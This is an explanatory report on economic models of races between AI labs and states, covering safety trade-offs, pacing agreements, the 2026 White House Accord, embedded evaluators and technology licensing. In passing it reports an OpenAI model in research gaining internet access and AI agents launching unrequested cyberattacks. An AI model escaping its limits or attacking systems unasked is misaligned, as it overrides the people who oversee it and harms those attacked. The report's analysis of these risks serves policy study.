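When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. To catch up, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. Its expected payoff from losing is s(1 − E), where E is the enmity between teams. The runner-up prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/E, so the leader chooses that level. At full enmity (E = 1), a leader ahead by 1 can take every precaution, but one ahead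 by 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

Openness can also reduce the danger. With two teams, an M of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume that luck also matters, so a lead only improves the odds. They call a race decisive if a small lead improves the odds a lot. A state gains little by cutting corners if a small lead raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but it is much more tempted if the same lead raises that chance to 90%, and decisive races are usually more dangerous.

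Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. If they discover they are close, they take more risks to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

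### How long a lab would wait

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how many months competing AI labs would take to get through a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and a disaster at any lab destroys what all of them would have earned.

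The hazard is the monthly rate of disaster, given that none has occurred yet. The monthly hazards add up to the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of disaster over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives an 11% probability of disaster.

Delay has two effects on this total. It gives safety researchers more time, and in Gan's main scenario a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. But it also means spending more months with a dangerous system. The net reduction in cumulative hazard if every lab takes one month longer is V, which Gan calls the value of a month. The other symbols are:

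- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- B is what each lab will be worth at the end if there is no disaster, whether or not it leads the market.
- Π is the prize, the extra value that goes to the lab that wins commercial leadership.
- π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value, Π/(Π + NB).
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of it multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

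Gan's scenario has three labs, an r of 0.25%, a π of 0.5 and a κ of 0.075. With this κ, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If B is 1, the prize is worth 3. Three level labs each have a one-third chance of winning it, so each expects to end up with 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose one of these labs considers taking a month longer while the others keep their pace.

1. It makes only its own AI safer, so the cumulative hazard falls by V/3. That raises the lab's expected payoff by about the same fraction.
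2. It gets its payoff a month later, which costs it 0.25%.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3, this is a loss of 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expected.

The lab therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. For any number of labs, the condition is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

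If a common rule slows every lab equally, all the labs' systems become safer, so the full V counts. No lab loses ground to a rival, so the prize drops out of the calculation. The labs then do better by waiting whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

Racing labs facing a 75% probability of disaster would accept a month's delay by all three only if it lowered that probability to below about 73%. Under a common rule, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

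### From thresholds to months

Labs slow down until another month of delay is no longer worth its cost. In Gan's main scenario, this gives the following results:

| | Lowest V at which labs wait (per month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
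| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A lab that spends only 0.06% of its computing power on research still completes the takeoff in under six years because its total computing power doubles every six months. For the same reason, cutting research's share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. If the common rule could delay the end by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the probability of disaster would be 47%.

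Gan assumed the speed of the race, so the model does not show that real labs race this hard. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and chose the κ that would make this their best choice. Gan also assumed the prize share and the discount rate. If κ stays the same but the prize is a quarter of the labs' combined value instead of half, the labs put 8% of their computing power into research and the probability of disaster falls to 49%.

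How fast labs race also depends on the estimated danger. If racing carried a 25% probability of disaster, labs would wait for a V of only 1.7% a month, and a common rule would reduce the probability to about 4%. If the probability were below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard would make labs put more than half their computing power into research, even with no prize for being ahead. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

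Delay is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A short takeoff also weakens the case for waiting, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month is more dangerous. With κ unchanged, labs facing a takeoff of a year or less would race at the maximum speed the model allows.

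Labs offset part of the benefit of more safety work by speeding up. In the main scenario, they devote 5% of their computing power to safety. If they all had to devote 25%, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the probability of disaster would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

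The common rule in the model is the one that is best for the labs. It leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what everyone else would lose in a disaster.

### The prize and the shared danger

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for a prize and because each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan measures the effect of each cause by removing one at a time.

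The probability of disaster is 75% when labs race and 6% under the common rule. How much of this 69-point gap the contest for the prize explains depends on whether it is removed first or last. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the probability would fall by 63 points to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If each lab instead began by counting all the danger from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

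The two results differ because the effects of the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. Neither cause alone produces anything close to the full race. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the results from the two orders are averaged. If racing carried a 25% probability of disaster, the contest's average share would fall to 44%, and the uncounted danger would account for more than half.

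Policies that address only one cause could therefore still slow the labs a lot. Merging all three labs would remove both causes, and in principle so would publishing every finding immediately.

### More competitors

In Gan's model, adding a lab makes each one race harder because there is another rival to take the prize from and each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger. The table above assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five.

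Each new lab in that model also brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Fragmentation is dangerous in both models, but in the first a newcomer adds to the total effort, while in the second it only changes how firms use existing resources.

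Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

Suppose building AGI brings a profit of 10 if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A firm building AGI alone would expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so it would not start. If a rival is already building it, staying out gives −12, because the firm bears the risk of catastrophe with no chance of profit. Joining the race gives it a 50% chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff to −8.5. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

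With these invented numbers, both firms staying out is also an equilibrium, so they are in a stag hunt and need assurance more than enforcement. The second firm would also do better to stay out if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe above about 38%.

The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, firms may put enough of these resources into safety to lower the risk of catastrophe, but above it, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few labs.

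More competitors can even make a race safer under special conditions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3% if teams know only their own capability, M is 5, and enmity is 0.5. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

### What coming first is worth

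How fast rivals race depends heavily on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to succeed is than the others. If this advantage were half as large in Gan's main scenario, the three labs would take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of disaster would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would race at maximum speed.

The size of the advantage depends on whether rivals can catch up later. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies, one of which gets a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence. The leader may have better AI, use it more widely and own more of the hardware it runs on. Each of these leads tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but a lead in one area can also increase the lead in another.

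Let λ₁ be the rate at which the technology lead would shrink by itself, and λ₂ the same for the lead in how widely the economy uses AI. Wider use improves the technology, because developers learn from it, with strength β. Better technology leads to wider use with strength ρ. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose the two leads are equally large and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the leads shrink by about 10% a year, and the follower gradually catches up. If both are 0.3, the leads grow by about 10% a year, so the leader can pull away even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

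A shortage of hardware does not necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and learn more. If λ₃ is the rate at which the hardware lead would shrink and μ is how strongly extra income speeds up its growth, the lead grows when

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ − μ)

If both shrinkage rates are 20% and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. If the leader reinvests more and μ is 0.1, a β of just over 0.2 is enough.

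The lead can also grow without either loop if better AI directly speeds up AI research. This was by far the most common route to extreme dominance in Sytsma's 4,000 simulations. In about half of them, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those cases included technology that improved itself. The gap tends to close in only about a fifth of all the simulations.

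These shares depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew each parameter at random, so they are not probabilities. A lead is self-reinforcing in more than 60% of the range for technology, which partly explains why dominance is frequent. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so its estimate of the prize leaves out the risk of disaster that the racing models include.

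A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. If leads are self-reinforcing, rivals have a reason to race for every extra month of lead as well as for first place.

The advantage is smaller if the follower can still respond after losing. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower tried to restrict the leader's access to chips and its supply chains once the leader's income was five times the follower's. When AI was not improving itself, moderately strong measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases that would otherwise have reached it, compared with only 6% when AI was improving itself.

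A country may keep its advantage over foreign rivals even if the lab that created it loses customers and researchers to other domestic labs. In that case, the government would have more reason to race than the labs do.

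## When rivals hold back without being forced

In most of the racing models, each rival chooses its speed or its precautions once. Real AI companies can watch each other and change course, so if one slows down, its rivals may slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two firms that care only about profit would hold development to a safe speed without a government making them.

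### A safety line that moves

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. It could then happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. If both firms pause, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, because the system that got ahead still exists.

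Profits depend on capability in two ways:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profit.
- β, which is smaller than α, is the rate at which its rival's development at full speed lowers it.

When both firms race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β. When both keep to the speed of safety research, it grows at only g(α − β), but they avoid the danger. Pacing together is at least as good for them as racing together if the danger they avoid outweighs the growth they give up:

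effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The actual hazard may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety research. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would reduce a racing firm's expected profits by as much as the actual hazard does.

A firm whose rival races no matter what loses more by slowing down, because the rival's progress keeps cutting into its profit. A firm in the lead would slow down for such a rival only if

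effective hazard > (1 − g)α

With an α of 2, a β of 1 and a g of 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, which gives three cases:

| Effective hazard | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can both firms pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Below the first cutoff, the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects to earn more if both race than if both pace. They race even though an endless race eventually leads to disaster, because they discount the distant future and the only harm they count is their own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to society would be more willing to pace.

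The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the middle case exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the first cutoff falls to 0.25 and the second stays at 1. Stronger rivalry therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because firms whose gains largely cancel out lose less when both slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity always made teams less careful.

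### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. The leader is level with safety research, the follower is 0.1 behind, and the discount rate is 3 per unit of time. Only the leader can reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the more capable system.

Suppose the leader slows to 0.5, the speed of safety research, while the follower races and will go on racing whatever happens.

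1. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no danger, and the leader's profit stays level because its own progress adds as much as the follower's takes away. As a multiple of the leader's initial rate of profit, this period is worth 0.150.
2. Both firms then race. Racing from that point is worth 0.345, but the wait reduces this to 0.189 in today's terms.

Slowing down is worth 0.3396 in total, and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the follower would instead start pacing once it had caught up, the second part of the value of slowing down would be 0.220 and the total would be 0.370. The leader would then do better to slow down. As in a stag hunt, its best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

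The leader loses its lead either way. Even in the equilibrium where both companies end up pacing, the follower races until it has caught up. A company that wants to stay ahead for its own sake would consider this a major loss.

The firms could also agree that both will pace, and that both will race forever if either breaks the agreement. That threat is believable as long as the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, since racing is then the best reply to a racing rival. But cooperation between the firms may not be safe for anyone else, because under some conditions they can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety research than by pacing.

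Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research all favour pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 no matter how far the firms are ahead of safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps less if the danger grows in proportion to how far ahead the firms are. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development, because racing firms pull ahead so slowly that the danger stays low for a long time.

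Whether firms wait also depends on where they start. Firms already ahead of safety research face the danger while they wait for the research to catch up. If the hazard is 0.9 throughout and one unit of time is five years, two evenly matched firms would wait only if the research took less than about seven months to catch up. The discount rate in this example is a very high 60% a year, and more patient firms would wait longer.

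### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. Once the rival starts racing too, both move at the same speed, so the firm that broke the agreement keeps its lead.

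Below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the second, it can hold however long the lag is. In between, it holds only if the lag is no longer than a certain limit. These limits use the numbers above, with one unit of time again standing for five years and a hazard that is the same at any distance ahead:

| Hazard while racing (per year) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
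|---|---|
| 12% | 5 months |
| 14% | 12 months |
| 16% | 21 months |
| 18% | 37 months |

A longer lag turns the trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 18% a year and a lag of four years, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, but a firm that secretly races while the other paces gets 0.406.

The model assumes, too optimistically, that a system can do no damage until its owner deploys it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable AI models after one that it was still researching gained limited access to the internet. If systems can be dangerous before deployment, racing in secret puts everyone at risk sooner, including the firm that does it.

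### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has two countries choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of still coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

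(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by being the only one to accelerate. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that this gain is 2.4. Each country's payoff then depends on the cost as follows:

| | Cost of 2 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Only the other accelerates | 1.6 | 0.6 |
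| Both accelerate | 4 | 3 |

At a cost of 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. At a cost of 3, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, so they are in a trust game.

Abraham and colleagues then let AGI arrive at an unknown time. Until it does, the countries earn something each round from ordinary AI progress. Suppose they choose a pace and stick to it. At a cost of 2, accelerating alone brings an extra 0.4 when AGI arrives. To offset this, the normal pace would have to earn about 0.04 more per round from ordinary progress than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 0.4 more if the chance is 50%.

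At a cost of 3, a nearer AGI has the opposite effect. Countries can then keep to the normal pace even if accelerating alone would earn one of them up to 0.07 more per round in the meantime when the chance of arrival is 10%, or up to 0.6 more when it is 50%. The belief that AGI is close therefore encourages racing only among countries that think the prize outweighs the danger, and it encourages restraint among those that think the opposite.

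*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it wins, its system is safe.

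The model has four possible situations:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Putting numbers into the formulas shows how the situation depends on C and on the gap between the states. In this example, the winner's advantage is 1, so losing is worth nothing, and luck has only a small effect.

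| | States level | One state ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Among evenly matched states, trust matters over a wide range, and reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the point at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.8. When one state is well ahead, reassurance from the leader would not persuade the laggard to pause. The laggard would pause only if the winner's advantage were smaller or it feared catastrophe more.

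More uncertainty has a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in their formula one of the states always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes the winner depend more on luck. A state can also win while pausing, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

They argue that governments may be moving towards a pause because concern about AI has grown since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. This is indirect evidence about C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Governments might also disagree about the 15% chance. If it were 5%, level states could sustain a mutual pause only if C were above 2.9.

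All three models depend on a similar comparison between what a rival would gain and lose by racing alone. Rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, but could still gain by racing alone. They are in a trust game if racing alone would not benefit them, either because the added danger would outweigh the gain or because the others would notice and respond soon enough to take the gain away.

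The models differ on whether a rival would hold back while the other raced. In the RAND model it never would, because the first country to accelerate exposes both to the full danger, and the second adds none by joining in. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a cautious state might still win, and the world would then get a safe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down keeps everyone safe until the follower catches up. Restraint without trust is therefore possible only if one party's caution reduces the danger by itself. Such caution probably reduces the danger when a single lab is well ahead, but much less when several are level.

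### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast AI advances.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

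His plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second may need government support, partly because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult.

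Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In all these models, however, a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down, and voicing support requires no sacrifice. Steps that do require one are better evidence of a company's intentions. Critics also suspect that government limits would mainly protect incumbents.

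### A six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage from Amodei's second essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

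The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's example of a takeoff, expects a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a modeled median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

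Amodei was writing about the company's competitive position and the forecasters about dangerous capabilities, but the two are connected. In Gan's racing model, if one of three evenly matched labs arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 30.9%. If it arrives three days late, its chance falls only to 33.2%. If the forecasters are right, the delay added little safety and also did little harm to Anthropic's competitive position, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a large loss.

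The forecasters expect more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop stronger ones. They compare two lengths:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

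These figures are medians of wide ranges. They assume that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff. The figure for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period delays progress more than a late training run does because it affects AI's contribution to research, which is now driving much of the acceleration.

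OpenAI's pause had a different cause. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When it resumed, models in training had no live internet access. A company might do this without expecting anything from its rivals, because another escape could have harmed its own business. The pause shows that labs sometimes stop when they can easily see a danger to themselves, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would stop to reduce a danger they share.

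### Who has to join

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause left other companies free to continue. Gan calculates how much one lab's restraint would achieve in a race between three:

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Research share of each rival | Probability of disaster | Probability if all three slowed down as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
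| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. Its two rivals slow down somewhat, because their chances of winning have risen and they now have more to lose in a disaster. But when a lab slows down only slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less, they speed up.

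Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. This result follows partly from the assumption that labs choose their research shares only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can respond to a broken pledge, so a pledge can hold if the danger is great enough and the response is quick enough. Which result fits real labs better depends on how soon they would find out that a rival had broken its pledge.

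In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes another kind of response, a "Race to the Top" in which a company with good safety practices attracts employees and customers, and its competitors copy the practices to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become more interested in them. Competitors could copy safety measures that help them recruit, but they are less likely to copy a decision to slow down, because a company that slows down loses part of its lead.

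Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current safety practices fall far short of what is needed, and because a company can set a good example from second place.

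Chinese companies complicate any agreement among American ones. Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If US companies moved at half speed while Chinese ones continued at the Americans' former pace, a six-month lead would disappear in a year and a 12-month lead in two. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is still possible in this situation, but only if the follower joins in once it has caught up.

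Amodei thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

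They disagree partly about which game the US and China are in. In a trust game, a pause that set the US back could persuade China that restraint is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up, regardless of what it believed about American intentions. Lifland's plan limits the loss if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, though the US would still have given up part of its lead to find out.

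### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator examines the company from outside.
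4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although according to its text, Congress might later turn these steps into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Because the Accord does not limit speed, Gan expects it to leave each lab's incentive to speed up essentially unchanged, even if Congress made the four layers compulsory. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but racing labs would again offset part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed. Racing labs would then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the probability back up to 66%. Faster racing also cancelled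 about a quarter to a third of the gain from the larger improvements Gan tested.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. Firms that pace move as fast as safety research does, so they give up less by pacing when it speeds up. An accord that doesn't address speed could therefore still encourage restraint, but it would have to speed up safety research, and audits may only confirm that companies follow their existing practices.

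The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In a trust game such meetings could help, since companies that know each other's plans have less reason to race out of fear. The meetings would be more useful if the companies also disclosed how advanced their unreleased models were, but the Accord does not even require them to publish the audit results.

### Evaluators inside the labs

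An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could help rivals notice sooner when a company has broken an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms can benefit from committing to such scrutiny. In the example with a hazard of 14% a year, pacing would fail if rivals learned of each other's progress after 18 months, but it could hold if evaluators cut that delay to six months.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in independent evaluators. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), six people from the non-profit evaluator METR have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

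These arrangements are mainly for checking whether a company's safety practices are adequate. To support an agreement on speed, evaluators would also have to report how quickly a company's internal models are improving, and rivals would have to find out in time to respond. Redactions and delays make this harder, but companies have an understandable reason for them, since a detailed account of how a model improved could help a rival catch up. An evaluator could avoid much of that problem by reporting only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit. Neither the Accord nor any other agreement between the labs currently sets such a limit.

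## When a firm gains by shutting rivals out

The owner of a better technology can keep it to itself or let rivals use it for a fee. As in the earlier example of the two carmakers, the owner gains by shutting a rival out when it would lose more by sharing than the rival would pay for access. A rival will pay at most what access adds to its own profit, so the owner will share for a one-off fee only if sharing raises the two firms' joint profit.

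### Licensing a better technology

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, find that equally efficient competitors tend to license minor innovations to each other but not major ones. A standard example shows why. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 60 to make. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. In equilibrium, a firm's output is

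(100 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost)/3

and its profit is the square of that output. Both firms therefore make 13.3 units and earn about 178. If one of them finds a cheaper method, their profits before any fee are:

| Unit cost with the new method | Does the rival get a licence? | Innovator's profit | Rival's profit | Joint profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 711 | 44 | 756 | 66.7 |
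| 40 | Yes | 400 | 400 | 800 | 60 |
| 20 | No | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 60 |
| 20 | Yes | 711 | 711 | 1,422 | 46.7 |

If the new method cuts unit cost from 60 to 40, the innovator loses 311 by sharing it and the rival gains 356, so any fee between those amounts leaves both better off. If the method cuts unit cost to 20, the innovator would lose 889 by sharing and the rival would gain only 711, so the innovator does better to keep the method to itself. Hsu and Wang's *On the Licensing of Innovations under Strategic Delegation* shows that in this kind of market a fixed-fee licence is profitable only if the saving per unit is less than two-thirds of the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the old unit cost. Here the highest price is 100 and the old unit cost is 60, so the saving must be less than about 26.7.

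Sharing a new method cuts the rival's costs, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which lowers the price. When the saving is large, a rival without the method produces little or nothing, so the innovator would give up a near-monopoly by sharing. At a unit cost of 20, excluding the rival raises the two firms' combined profit by 178 but leaves their customers 622 worse off.

The innovator can earn more from a per-unit royalty than from a fixed fee. Suppose its unit cost is 40 and it charges the rival a royalty of 20 per unit. The rival's cost, including the royalty, stays at 60, so it competes no harder than before. The innovator earns 844, made up of 711 from its own sales and 133 in royalties, compared with at most 756 under a fixed fee. Such a royalty is profitable for any cost saving below 40, but customers don't benefit because the price stays at 66.7. AI companies that don't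 release their models openly usually charge by use in a similar way.

Limited capacity can make sharing an innovation worthwhile even when the innovation is large. Fauli-Oller and Sandonís (2022), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs*, study firms whose costs rise as they produce more. Suppose the innovator's first unit costs 20 and the rival's costs 60, but each extra unit costs either firm 0.5 more than the last. A licence then raises joint profit from about 1,179 to about 1,306, because two firms can split production more cheaply than one can do most of it.

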